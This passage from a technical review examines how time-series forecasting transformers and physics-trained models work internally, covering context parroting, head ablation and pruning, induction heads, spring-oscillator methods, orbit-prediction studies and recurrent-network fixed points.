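| Electrocardiograms | 0.624 | 0.684 (Moirai) |
| Electronic circuits | 0.083 | 0.111 (Chronos) |
| Coupled oscillators (simulated) | 0.004 | 0.004 (Moirai) |

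These systems suit parroting because they keep returning to earlier states. A series that climbs steadily never does, so parroting would copy values that are too low, a limit Zhang and Gilpin note. They also found that Chronos must do more than copy, since it beat parroting when the input was short, possibly by continuing the local trend.

A low score against this baseline doesn't show that a model copies, either. TimesFM, Time-MoE and Chronos-Bolt mostly lost to it because their forecasts flattened out towards the average. The evidence that Chronos copies is that its forecasts look like earlier stretches of the input. Editing the input could test this. If the 20 in the example becomes 25, the last three readings still match the same stretch, and a model that copies should forecast 25. A model that averaged everything in the right-hand column would raise its forecast by only about 0.6.

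### Attention as kernel regression

One attention head can do most of what this algorithm does. Statisticians have long estimated an unknown value by averaging known ones, with larger weights for cases that resemble the new one. This is kernel regression, and the bandwidth sets how quickly the weights fall as the resemblance declines. Bao and colleagues use a known correspondence between this method and attention. If all the keys have the same length, the attention weights are

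$$w_i\ \propto\ \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert\mathbf q-\mathbf k_i\rVert^2}{2\tau}\Big),\qquad \tau=\sqrt d,$$

with the same queries **q**, keys **k** and vector length *d* as in the standard attention formula. The head gives most weight to tokens whose keys are close to the query.

For the squared distances in the parroting table, a bandwidth of τ = 0.1 gives the closest stretch over 99% of the weight, and the forecast is 19.99, practically a copy. With τ = 1,000, all eight stretches get nearly equal weight and the forecast is 13.2, close to the plain average of 13.1. Bao and colleagues call heads of the first kind sharp and heads of the second kind diffuse. A forecast made from diffuse heads alone would tend towards the average, which is a common failure of these models.

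In a real head, *d* is fixed, so sharpness depends on how large the queries and keys are. Keys also differ in length, and longer ones can attract more attention whether or not they are close to the query. Bao and colleagues include this effect in their fuller formula, but the effect depends on the input, so knowing the weights isn't enough to predict it.

Chronos-T5 has sharp heads whose attention moves along the input one step at a time as the forecast advances, as copying should produce. Removing 32% of the heads, starting with the most diffuse, left the copying intact. Removing one sharp head, head 10 of layer 4, ruined the forecasts of a monthly series and a chaotic system. The effect was weaker in other examples. A forecast that was already flat stayed flat without a sharp head, and another lost its structure only after six sharp heads were removed.

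This is good evidence that sharp heads matter more than diffuse ones, at least in the series shown, but weaker evidence that head 10 does the copying. The study shows example forecasts but gives no average over a test set. Zeroing can also overstate a head's importance, so replacing the head's output with its average value would be a fairer test. A further test could use the edited series from the parroting example, patching only head 10's output from the run with 25 into the run with 20 to see whether the forecast rises.

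### Choosing heads by stable rank

Bao and colleagues wanted to find the unimportant heads from the weights alone, without running any data. A head scores two tokens by multiplying their vectors with a combined matrix *W_Q W_K*ᵀ. The singular values σ of that matrix say how strongly the head compares tokens along each of several directions. Stable rank counts how many of these directions matter:

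$$\mathrm{sr}=\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\dots}{\sigma_{\max}^2}.$$

A head with singular values of 4, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 18/16 = 1.125, so it compares tokens along little more than one direction. With values of 2, 2 and 2, the stable rank is 12/4 = 3. Bao and colleagues expected heads with a low stable rank to be specialised and often sharp, and heads with a high stable rank to smooth broadly.

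However, stable rank ignores scale. Singular values of 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01 also give 1.125, but a head with values that small would attend to every token almost equally. Bao and colleagues' own proof that attention sharpens uses the actual sizes of the singular values. The rule's uneven results are therefore unsurprising. Removing heads from high to low stable rank did the least damage in several layers, but the reverse order was better in others, with no consistent pattern across depth. Bao and colleagues report the better order for each layer.

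After settling the order, they found the fewest heads each layer could keep with the model's error staying within 1% of normal. They then cut several layers to their minimums at once and also removed some MLPs.

| Model | Heads removed | MLPs removed | Rise in MASE | Rise in CRPS | Tasks at least 5% worse, of 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5 | 28% | 2 | 6.12% | 5.86% | 52 |
| Toto 1.0 | 29% | 0 | 3.54% | 3.60% | 26 |
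| Toto 1.0 | 29% | 1 | 8.54% | 8.73% | 51 |
| Toto 1.0 | 43% | 0 | 10.10% | 9.97% | 57 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 28% | 6 | 4.24% | 0.19% | 38 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 42% | 6 | 10.71% | 6.42% | 57 |

Bao and colleagues summarise this as removing 28% of the heads and some MLPs for a loss of 6% or less, which is fair as an average if we round the TimesFM figure down. But the top five models on GIFT-Eval in Meyer and colleagues' comparison were only about 5% apart, so a leading model that got 6% worse would lose its place. More than half of TimesFM's tasks got at least 5% worse. Bao and colleagues plot the effect of removing Moirai's heads layer by layer, and a few datasets dominate Moirai's average.

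The figures may also be slightly optimistic, because Bao and colleagues used GIFT-Eval both to choose the layers and the order of removal and to score the result, and the public version of Chronos-Bolt had already been trained on GIFT-Eval data. But removing the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers of TimesFM ruined the forecasts shown in the paper, so the heads in these layers are not interchangeable and some of them are needed.

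### Induction heads in language models and in Chronos

Language models have a well-studied copying mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains it with the sequence A B C A B, where a model that detects the repetition should predict C. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) shows how two attention layers are enough to do this. A head in the first layer adds information about the previous token to each token's vector, so the vector for C records that B came before it. At the final B, a head in the second layer, called the induction head, uses that record to attend to C and raise its probability.

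Zhang and Gilpin point out that induction heads work much like parroting. An induction head matches one token, while parroting matches several in a row, but they suggest that a few induction heads together could match the longer sequence. They think this might explain why language models trained only on text can forecast time series at all.

Removal experiments support the role of induction heads in language models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their predictions of artificial sequences to chance level. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. Without its induction heads, a 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance, so other parts of it could still predict the sequences to some extent.

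No single head is essential for copying in language models, though. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of 500 words, repeated one of them, and measured the probability assigned to the word that had followed it in the list. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, this probability was 0.0042 with one induction head removed, 0.0014 with ten and 0.0001 with thirty. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. If losing one head really can make copying fail in Chronos-T5, that model has much less backup for copying than these language models do.

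Bao and colleagues tested whether the sharp heads in Chronos-T5 are induction heads. They gave the model 32 random tokens repeated four times and looked for heads that attended to the earlier occurrence of the current token and also raised the probability of the correct next one. Of the 144 heads, 12 passed this test and 10 counted as sharp, with 2 in both groups. They describe this overlap as better than random. But chance alone would produce an average overlap of 0.83 heads, and an overlap of two or more about one time in five, so the result could easily be a coincidence.

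The test may not suit Chronos-T5 well. Its encoder reads in both directions, so the vector for an earlier value can already contain the value that came next, and the model doesn't need the two-step mechanism found in language models. Random tokens also make a jagged series unlike anything the model normally copies. Better inputs would repeat smooth stretches with small differences, as the 13 readings do.

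Copying looks different in Chronos-Bolt, which reads patches. Given a chaotic series, the small version copied its own earlier forecast more closely than it copied the input. Many of the heads with sharply focused attention stayed on one place in the input, near where the copied stretch seemed to begin, while the heads whose attention moved along step by step were more diffuse. These observations come from one example series.

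### When a part is in use but removing it does nothing

Suppose two heads both detect the daily cycle, each contributes 1, and the next layer responds to their sum but never by more than 1:

$$y=\min(1,\ a+b),\qquad a=b=1.$$

Removing either of the two heads that detect the cycle leaves *y* at 1, and removing both takes it to 0. A researcher who removes one head at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters. Patching has the same problem, because if one head's output is replaced with a zero from another run, the other head still outputs 1 and *y* doesn't change. A circuit built from these tests would leave out both heads.

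This happens in real networks. In GPT-2 small, three "name mover" heads help choose which of two names ends a sentence. When *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) removed them, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, and eight other heads took over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured a drop of 0.28 from 2.57, or 11%. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each separately. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for many heads in the later layers of several models, though it was never complete.

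The remedy is to remove parts together. Gong and colleagues first remove a set of heads known to be important, then measure how much more damage removing each remaining head does than it did in the intact model. The damage increases greatly for a backup head and not at all for an irrelevant one. Given a randomly chosen pair of one of the eight known backups and one other head, this method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model.

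This method needs a known set to start from, and no forecaster has a circuit as well documented as the one in GPT-2 small. When Gong and colleagues started from the wrong three heads, chosen to do similar damage, the score fell to 40%, slightly worse than guessing. Without a starting set, there are soon too many combinations to test. The 144 heads that Bao and colleagues tested in Chronos-T5 make 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 11 billion sets of six. Removing many parts at once also pushes the network further from the states that real inputs produce.

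Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent compensation for a removed head comes from later units behaving as they always do, not from a backup switching on. Suppose a head adds 3 to the right answer's score and a later unit always subtracts a third of whatever the head adds. Removing the head loses 3 but also removes the subtraction of 1, which looks like a partial repair. Varying the head's signal gradually instead of deleting it separates the two accounts, because a backup would switch on abruptly at some point, while a unit that always subtracts a fixed share would change in a straight line. In four language models, 68 of the 81 units they tested changed in a roughly straight line. By their account, setting a part to zero changes its signal by an arbitrary amount, which can be larger or smaller than any change that occurs on real inputs.

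So a middle layer that Bao and colleagues could remove may be unused, or it may have a duplicate elsewhere. In TimesFM, they cut down seven layers, each to the point where that cut alone worsened performance by at most 1%. All seven cuts together, plus cuts to two MLPs, worsened it by 6.12%. If the layers had duplicated one another, the combined loss could have been far above 7%, the sum of the seven individual limits. For Toto's four layers, that sum would be 4%, and the measured loss was 3.54%. These results fit small, separate contributions from each layer better than they fit duplication, but they aren't conclusive, because the individual losses may have been well below 1%.

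In Toto, removing one feed-forward block (MLP) as well as the heads raised the loss from 3.54% to 8.54%. If removing the same MLP with the heads in place raises the loss by much less than 5 percentage points, the MLP and the heads were compensating for each other.

A benchmark average can also hide the importance of a part that is essential only occasionally, such as a head that responds only to sudden level shifts. As with Mishra's latents, researchers should compare how much removing the head harms forecasts on series with and without shifts before they call it redundant.

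### Is there anything universal to find?

All of this assumes that a model trained on electricity, heartbeats and shop sales has general temporal features worth looking for. Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that universal time series models rest on a category error. They call images and language modalities, in which the same rules hold throughout. An edge in a photograph follows the same optics whether it outlines a cat or a car. They see a time series as only a container, a format for numbers in order. A spike in a share price, a heartbeat and a turbine's vibration have different causes and call for different forecasts.

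They frame this in terms of symmetries, meaning changes to the data that leave its rules intact. They argue that doubling every value makes no difference to a financial return series but can turn a healthy electrocardiogram into one that indicates disease. If no symmetry holds in every field, a universal model has no common structure to exploit, and they suspect it becomes an expensive smoothing filter.

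Their example is the series 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which could be a random walk with an upward drift, which should keep rising, or a control system approaching a target of 10, which should slow down. They argue that a model given only the numbers has to hedge between the two. As stated, the example fails. Their control system closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap at each step, so after 1 and 2 it would continue 2.89, 3.68, 4.38, which a model could distinguish from a steady rise. The general point still holds, because the two would be hard to distinguish with noisy readings or a more distant target. But in that case hedging is correct, and a forecaster that outputs quantiles can express the uncertainty.

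The case for shared features doesn't require shared causes. Dai and colleagues accept that some fields share smoothness and seasonality, and they support models for groups of related fields, such as electricity demand and traffic. A regularity can also be useful without being an exact symmetry. Many kinds of series have cycles, even if no rule holds for every series. Copying is perhaps the best example. The parroting algorithm has no built-in information about hearts or circuits, but it forecast both with lower average error than the foundation models did. A head that finds a similar stretch and repeats what followed is not a smoothing filter, and it can work in any field where past patterns recur.

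Dai and colleagues also accept that universal models score well on benchmarks, but attribute much of this to memorisation and leaked test data. Even if they are wrong about that, their argument is a useful warning about labels. A latent labelled "level shift up" may be active for both a patient's heart rate and a shop's sales, even when the right forecast is a return to normal for the heart rate and a lasting change for the sales. Patching could show whether the model treats the two alike. A researcher would copy the level-shift activations from a sales series into a heart-rate series with the same normalised shape. If the forecast changed as it does for sales, the activations would carry information about the field as well as the shift. If it didn't change, the feature would be as general as its label suggests, at least for those two fields.

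## Transformers trained on oscillators and planetary orbits

Explanations of pretrained forecasters are hard to check because nobody knows the right way to compute, for example, an electricity forecast. A mass on a spring is an easier test case because it follows a known equation, and there are only a few sensible ways to calculate its next position. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) trained small transformers on such springs. They listed three candidate methods, worked out which intermediate quantity each one has to compute, and looked for those quantities in the activations.

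### Three ways to predict a spring

Without friction, the position *x* and velocity *v* of the mass obey

$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{bmatrix}x\\v\end{bmatrix}=A\begin{bmatrix}x\\v\end{bmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{bmatrix}0&1\\-\omega^2&0\end{bmatrix},$$

where ω sets how fast it oscillates. Each series had 65 pairs of position and velocity, a time Δ*t* apart, and the transformers learned to predict each next pair. Both ω and Δ*t* varied from series to series, so a model had to infer what it needed from the earlier pairs.

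| Method | How it predicts the next pair | Intermediate quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep | combines several past pairs and their rates of change | *A*Δ*t* |
| Taylor expansion | adds up higher and higher derivatives of the latest pair | (*A*Δ*t*)^*j* |
| Matrix exponential | multiplies the latest pair by one exact matrix | *e*^(*A*Δ*t*) |

If θ = ωΔ*t* is the angle the oscillation advances in one step, the exact matrix is

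$$e^{A\Delta t}=\begin{bmatrix}\cos\theta&\sin\theta/\omega\\-\omega\sin\theta&\cos\theta\end{bmatrix}.$$

With 12 readings per cycle, θ is 30 degrees and a third-order Taylor expansion is almost as accurate, giving 0.863 for cos θ instead of 0.866. With two readings per cycle, it gives −3.93 instead of −1. Kantamneni and colleagues used time steps of up to a whole cycle, so a low-order expansion would fail badly on many of their series. The transformers predicted accurately, which is evidence against their using that method, even before any analysis of their internals.

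### Four criteria for saying that a model uses a method

Kantamneni and colleagues developed their criteria on an easier task. The model sees pairs of numbers with *y* = *wx*, then a new *x*, and has to predict *y*. The obvious intermediate is *w*, but a model can do without it. Given one pair (*x*₁, *y*₁) and a new *x*₂, it could compute *w* = *y*₁/*x*₁ and multiply by *x*₂, or it could compute *x*₂/*x*₁ and multiply by *y*₁. They required four things of a method:

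1. A probe can recover the intermediate from the activations.
2. Models that encode the intermediate better also predict better.
3. The intermediate explains most of the variance in some layer's activations.
4. Changing the intermediate inside the model changes the output as the method implies.

The third criterion uses a reverse probe, which predicts the activations from the intermediate. The fourth uses that probe to predict the activations for a different value of the intermediate, then puts them into the model. They tried this on 25 transformers of different sizes trained on *y* = *wx*. The larger ones usually encoded *w*, but setting it to 0.5 worked fully in only four of the 25 and partly in another five. In models that encoded *w*², the outputs corresponded to both 0.5 and −0.5, because they have the same square.

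They then applied the criteria to 25 transformers trained on frictionless springs.

| | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe score (R²) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between encoding and accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of activation variance explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Models that still beat a constant guess after replacement | 11 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

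For the last row, they replaced a layer's activations with what the reverse probe predicted from the true intermediate. Beating a constant guess is easy, but the best replacements based on the matrix exponential also had errors about ten times smaller than those based on the other two methods. When they changed Δ*t* in the intermediate, the outputs again followed the matrix exponential most closely. They concluded that the transformers probably use the matrix exponential, possibly alongside other methods.

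The two lower-scoring methods also score well above zero, so a researcher who had tested only one of them might have concluded that the model uses it. All three intermediates depend on ω and Δ*t*, so a model that encodes one also encodes something about the others. Kantamneni and colleagues checked this by building artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone. The lower-scoring methods' intermediates scored about as well on these as on the real activations, so their scores can be explained without assuming that the model uses those methods. The matrix exponential's score could have a similar explanation if the model uses a method other than the three tested.

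The much weaker results for springs with friction give some reason to suspect this. The matrix exponential explained at most 16% of the variance in any layer's activations, and all three methods together explained less than a quarter. Yet transformers trained only on springs that oscillate as they slow down could also predict the motion of springs with so much friction that they never oscillate. The transformers must have learned something that covers both cases, and Kantamneni and colleagues suggest it may be a method they didn't consider.

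### A recurrence that carries the same information

One method missing from the list needs no velocity at all. A frictionless oscillator obeys

$$x(t+1)=2\cos(\omega\Delta t)\,x(t)-x(t-1)$$

exactly, because sin(*a* + θ) + sin(*a* − θ) = 2 cos θ sin *a*. With 12 readings per cycle, the coefficient is 1.732. Starting from 0 and 0.5, the next values are 1.732 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.866 and 1.732 × 0.866 − 0.5 = 1, which is the peak of the wave. The velocity follows the same rule. Context parroting would also be exact here, since the value 12 steps back is always the right one to copy.

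The coefficient 2 cos θ is the sum of the two diagonal entries of the matrix exponential. A probe could therefore read two of the matrix's four entries perfectly from a model that used only the recurrence. The other two depend on sin θ, which is uncorrelated with cos θ when θ is spread evenly over a full cycle, as it was in this experiment. If the probe's score is an average over the four entries, the recurrence alone would produce about 0.5. The best model scored 0.84, so its activations also held information about sin θ. This favours the matrix exponential, although a model can hold information that its forecast doesn't use.

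The causal tests do less to distinguish the matrix exponential from the recurrence. If the activations contained only the recurrence's coefficient, the reverse probe could still reproduce them exactly, because it receives all four entries of the matrix, including cos θ. Replacing the original activations with the probe's output would then leave the forecast unchanged, and this result would be counted as evidence for the matrix exponential.

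With friction, the recurrence needs a second coefficient:

$$x(t+1)=2e^{-\gamma\Delta t}\cos(\omega'\Delta t)\,x(t)-e^{-2\gamma\Delta t}\,x(t-1),$$

where γ measures the friction and ω′ is the slightly lower frequency that it causes. If the friction is too strong for any oscillation, the cosine becomes a hyperbolic cosine, but the next value is still a weighted sum of the last two. A model that estimates the two weights from the series would handle both kinds of spring. That makes the recurrence a natural candidate for the case that the original three methods explain poorly.

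### Which intervention separates the methods

The two methods give the same result on every real oscillation, so a researcher has to create a case where they differ. For example, the researcher could take a wave of height 1 with 12 readings per cycle, in units where ω = 1, and change the model's internal estimate of θ from 30 to 60 degrees.

At the peak, *x* = 1, *v* = 0 and the previous position was 0.866. The matrix exponential now forecasts cos 60° = 0.5, while the recurrence forecasts 2 × 0.5 × 1 − 0.866 = 0.134. The difference is even clearer when the mass passes upwards through zero, because the recurrence multiplies its coefficient by a position of zero, so changing the coefficient doesn't change its forecast.

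| Change | Position forecast, matrix exponential | Position forecast, recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| θ from 30° to 60°, at the peak | falls from 0.866 to 0.5 | falls from 0.866 to 0.134 |
| θ from 30° to 60°, passing upwards through zero | rises from 0.5 to 0.866 | stays at 0.5 |
| Latest velocity raised by 0.1 | rises by 0.05 | no change |
| Previous position raised by 0.1 | no change | falls by 0.1 |

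In the last two rows, the altered reading would also disturb the model's estimate of θ, so the researcher would have to copy the part of the activations that holds this estimate from an unaltered run. The first two rows need little new work, because Kantamneni and colleagues already changed Δ*t* inside their models and could score the same runs against the recurrence's forecasts.

Real series rarely come with velocities, which makes the problem harder. A model that receives only positions and uses the matrix exponential must first estimate the velocity from the last two positions:

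$$\frac{v(t)}{\omega}=\frac{x(t)\cos\theta-x(t-1)}{\sin\theta}.$$

If we put this into the matrix formula, the sines cancel, leaving the recurrence. The two methods then give the same forecast for any input, including noisy and altered ones, and differ only in their intermediate steps. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to find the estimated velocity in the activations, change it, and check that the forecast changes. Changing θ before the model estimates the velocity wouldn't help, because both methods would again respond identically. Using past values in place of an unobserved velocity is called delay embedding. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) examines whether attention in a one-layer transformer works this way.

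### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied a broader question in a larger model. They asked whether a transformer that had learned to predict orbits would also learn something like Newton's law. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and the same law applied to many other problems.

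They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded positions every week in half of them and every six months in the rest. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from simply repeating the last position.

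To find out what the model had learned besides prediction, they used what they call an inductive bias probe. Unlike a linear probe, this method retrains the model on new tasks, to see what the model assumes when it has few examples. In Newton's theory, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities make up the state of a system, and everything else follows from them. The probe works as follows:

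1. Make up a task whose answers are a simple function of the state, and fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 examples.
2. Repeat this for 100 different tasks.
3. Take two new inputs and compare the copies' answers to them across all the tasks.
4. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state.

For orbits, the similarity between inputs *x_i* and *x_j* is essentially

$$\hat I(x_i,x_j)=-E_D\big[(\hat m_D(x_i)-\hat m_D(x_j))^2\big],$$

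where *m̂_D* is the copy fine-tuned on task *D*. If two planets are in nearly the same state, the oracle gives them nearly the same answer in every task, and so should any model that generalises from the state. The transformer didn't. Its copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force directly. Given the correct force at 1% of the points in our solar system, it predicted the force vectors poorly. They then trained it to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of predictions, including *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. For the oracle's predictions, it found Newton's law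 every time. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformer had learned piecemeal rules rather than a single law of gravity.

The five formulas show that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but not that the model applies a different law to each group of solar systems. All five samples were drawn at random from the same fine-tuned model's predictions on one test set, so the model was the same function throughout. The formulas differed because the search gave different results on different samples, as it can when predictions are inaccurate and no short formula fits them well.

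### Does the test measure what the model knows?

The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, which the model can't infer from the orbit. In the simulation, the planets don't pull on each other and the star hardly moves, so a heavy planet and a light one follow the same path. The planets' masses vary by a factor of 10,000. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two labelled points from each test orbit in the training data, but the model still had to memorise a constant for each planet, whereas the oracle received the masses.

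In an orbit with the average eccentricity in the data, the force changes by a factor of about 2.5 between the planet's nearest and farthest points from the star. The squared error used in fine-tuning is therefore much more sensitive to the planet's mass than to its changing distance.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbital experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models* and found that the model discarded speed and distance during fine-tuning and relied on constants such as mass. They argue that fine-tuning destroys the knowledge it is supposed to measure. Linear probes on the frozen model recovered the inverse-square relation in systems unlike the training data, with correlations above 0.90, but the correlation could fall to about 0.05 with methods that adapt the model.

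Two of Vafa and colleagues' checks show that unknown masses aren't the whole explanation. They divided each planet's force vectors by the largest force in its orbit, which cancels the mass, but the predictions were still poor. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements do reveal both masses. The search then returned the incorrect law *F* ∝ *m*₁/*e*^*r*, where *r* is the distance between the bodies. However, damage from fine-tuning could have affected both results.

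Vafa and colleagues point out that frozen probes also have a weakness, because they don't show which of the readable quantities the model uses. A correlation of 0.90 meets the first of Kantamneni and colleagues' criteria but doesn't test the fourth. Testing that would require changing the readable force inside the frozen model and checking whether the planet's predicted path changes accordingly.

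A model can also state a law and still fail this kind of test. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 points in time, with the size of the force at ten of them. They asked for the remaining values without telling the models that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor because the models, which can all state Newton's law when prompted, did not recognise that it applied.

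It is also unclear whether scores on the inductive bias probe predict how useful a model will be on new tasks. Vafa and colleagues tested this with the board game Othello. One score measured whether a model gave the same answer when the board was the same, and the other measured whether it told different boards apart. Pretraining left a transformer's first score at about 0.70 and lowered its second from 0.84 to 0.62. But after fine-tuning to judge which player had more pieces, the pretrained transformer was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one without pretraining.

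Across ten models, they report correlations of 0.48 to 0.96 between a combined score and accuracy on three such tasks, and conclude that models with better scores tend to transfer better. They omit the signs of these correlations. The correlations calculated from their tables have the same magnitudes but are negative, meaning that higher scores went with lower accuracy. This is largely because one untrained network had an extreme score.

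### Changing the bins, the noise and the context length

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) studied the same question with a modified model. They first suspected that dividing the coordinates into bins was causing problems. A transformer starts with a random vector for each bin, so it has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. They fitted a linear probe to the vectors in Vafa and colleagues' trained model and recovered the coordinates with an R² of about 0.86. Even with that R², the typical error over a range of 100 AU is 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn.

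The model predicts positions very precisely despite its poor map, so it must be able to recover them in some form that a linear probe on the first layer's vectors misses. Liu and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a model with such a map can't calculate distances, and so can't calculate gravity. Their experiments do show that the number of bins matters. In small transformers trained on sine waves, the error of the map grew with the number of bins *V* and fell with the amount of data *D*, roughly as *V*^1.33/*D*^1.15. Doubling the number of bins would therefore require about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

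The bins cause another difficulty, which has nothing to do with learning a map. Newton's force shows up in a series as the change from one step to the next,

$$\mathbf r(t+1)-2\,\mathbf r(t)+\mathbf r(t-1)\approx \mathbf a\,\Delta t^2,$$

where **r** is the planet's position and **a** its acceleration. For the Earth, with weekly readings, this is 0.0145 AU, or about one bin. For Jupiter it is one twenty-seventh of a bin. A model can't measure Jupiter's acceleration from three weekly readings this coarse, and has to use a long stretch of the orbit instead.

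Liu and colleagues then replaced the binned coordinates with continuous ones, which Vafa and colleagues had tried and found less accurate. Small errors built up when the model predicted from its own output, and the simulated planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding a moderate amount of random noise to the training inputs largely fixed this, and the continuous version then outperformed the binned one at every amount of data tested.

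Even so, the model became Newtonian only after its memory was shortened. Each score below is the highest R² that a linear probe reached at any layer. Here, the ellipse's shape means the lengths of its axes and a vector along the longer one.

| Positions the model can see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

They concluded that a model with a long memory fits an ellipse, as Kepler did, while one given only two positions computes the force, as Newton did. The long-memory model also made better predictions, because it could average out noise. Vafa and colleagues' model may therefore have failed to learn Newton's law because it had a better way to predict orbits.

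However, this result depends on every star in Liu and colleagues' data pulling equally hard, which makes two positions enough to determine the next one. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the stars' masses differ by up to a factor of ten, so a model with a memory of only two positions could not predict accurately. It would need at least a third position to tell a strong pull from a weak one.

Finding the force in the short-memory model is also less surprising than it looks, because by the formula above, the force is roughly a weighted sum of the last two positions and the next one. A linear probe could find it in any accurate model that holds all three, however the model makes its forecast. This can't explain the whole score, since the approximation fails when a planet passes close to its star. On the most elongated of the smallest orbits in the data, it gives a force of 19 at the closest point,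 where the true value is 100. But Liu and colleagues used only linear probes and no interventions, so they have shown that the force and the ellipse can be read from the models, but not that the models use them.

Researchers could test the difference by giving a planet a sudden push in the middle of its recorded path. A model that works from the latest positions and the force would continue along the new orbit, while a model that fits one ellipse to all 100 positions would forecast something between the old orbit and the new one. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a related test on video models, shaking the support of a hanging object. After training on such videos, the model Wan also predicted the motion accurately for new patterns of shaking and new objects. This is good evidence that Wan isn't replaying its training videos, but it doesn't show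 what calculation the model uses.

### Series without a known law

Researchers can list ways of forecasting electricity demand or shop sales, even though no one can list the laws behind them. For a daily cycle, the candidates include copying, averaging earlier days, fitting a wave and using the recurrence. Each method has an intermediate quantity, such as a lag, a coefficient or a phase, that a researcher can look for and change.

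Noise gives a clue to which of them training is likely to favour. For the imaginary city's daily cycle, with 24 readings per cycle and an average of 1,000 megawatts, the recurrence is

$$x(t+1)=1.932\,x(t)-x(t-1)+68.$$

If each reading has independent noise of 10 megawatts, that noise adds an error of about 22 megawatts to the recurrence's forecast, because the recurrence multiplies the latest reading's noise by 1.932 and adds the previous reading's. The error from noise is 10 megawatts when copying yesterday's value and only 2.2 when averaging the same hour over 21 days. Kantamneni and colleagues used noiseless data, where an exact one-step rule has no such disadvantage, so a model trained on real series may not learn the method that did best in their comparison.

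The tokens also change what to look for. With patches of 32 hours, each patch advances the daily cycle by 480 degrees, which is the same as 120. If **p**_*k* is the list of values in patch *k* after subtracting the mean, the recurrence between patches is

$$\mathbf p_{k+1}=2\cos(120^\circ)\,\mathbf p_k-\mathbf p_{k-1}=-\mathbf p_k-\mathbf p_{k-1}.$$

A researcher searching such a model for the coefficient 1.932 might find nothing, because the coefficient it needs is −1. A four-day cycle has the same coefficient, since it advances by 120 degrees per patch. The model could therefore forecast both cycles correctly without distinguishing between them, in which case a probe for the period could fail.

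The list of methods may also leave out the one that the model uses. In the spring experiment, the warning sign was that no candidate explained a large share of the activations. That measure would be less useful in a pretrained forecaster, whose activations hold much besides the daily cycle. A better measure would be how well each candidate predicts the change in the forecast when a researcher alters the intermediate value that candidate relies on. If a series of such changes moves the forecast substantially and none of the candidates predicts how, the model's method isn't on the list.

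## Recurrent networks explained by fixed points and attractors

With a recurrent network, researchers don't have to start from a list of candidate methods, because they can study the rule that the network applies at every step. The network keeps one vector **h**, its state, and updates it with each new input **x**:

$$\mathbf h_t=F(\mathbf h_{t-1},\mathbf x_t).$$

Anything the network remembers about earlier inputs must be in **h**. The rule *F* is nonlinear and the state may have hundreds of dimensions, so reading the weights explains little. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) proposed looking for states near which the rule becomes simple.

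### From a fixed point to a timescale

A fixed point is a state **h** that the rule *F* leaves unchanged. To find one, the researcher holds the input **x** constant, starts from a state the network visits during its task, and adjusts that state to minimise the squared distance between **h** and *F*(**h**, **x**). Sussillo and Barak repeat this from many starting states. They also keep slow points, where the state moves too little to matter over the length of the task.

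Near such a point the rule is almost linear. If **δ** is the state's distance from a fixed point and *J* is the matrix of the rule's derivatives there, then **δ**_*t* ≈ *J***δ**_{*t*−1}. Each eigenvector of *J* is a pattern of activity that the rule multiplies by a number λ, its eigenvalue, at every step. After *k* steps the pattern has λ^*k* times its original size, and it shrinks to 37% after

$$\tau=\frac{1}{|\ln|\lambda||}\ \text{steps}.$$

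For hourly data, the eigenvalues have simple meanings.

| Eigenvalue | Size after 24 steps | What the pattern does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8% | fades with a time constant of 9.5 hours |
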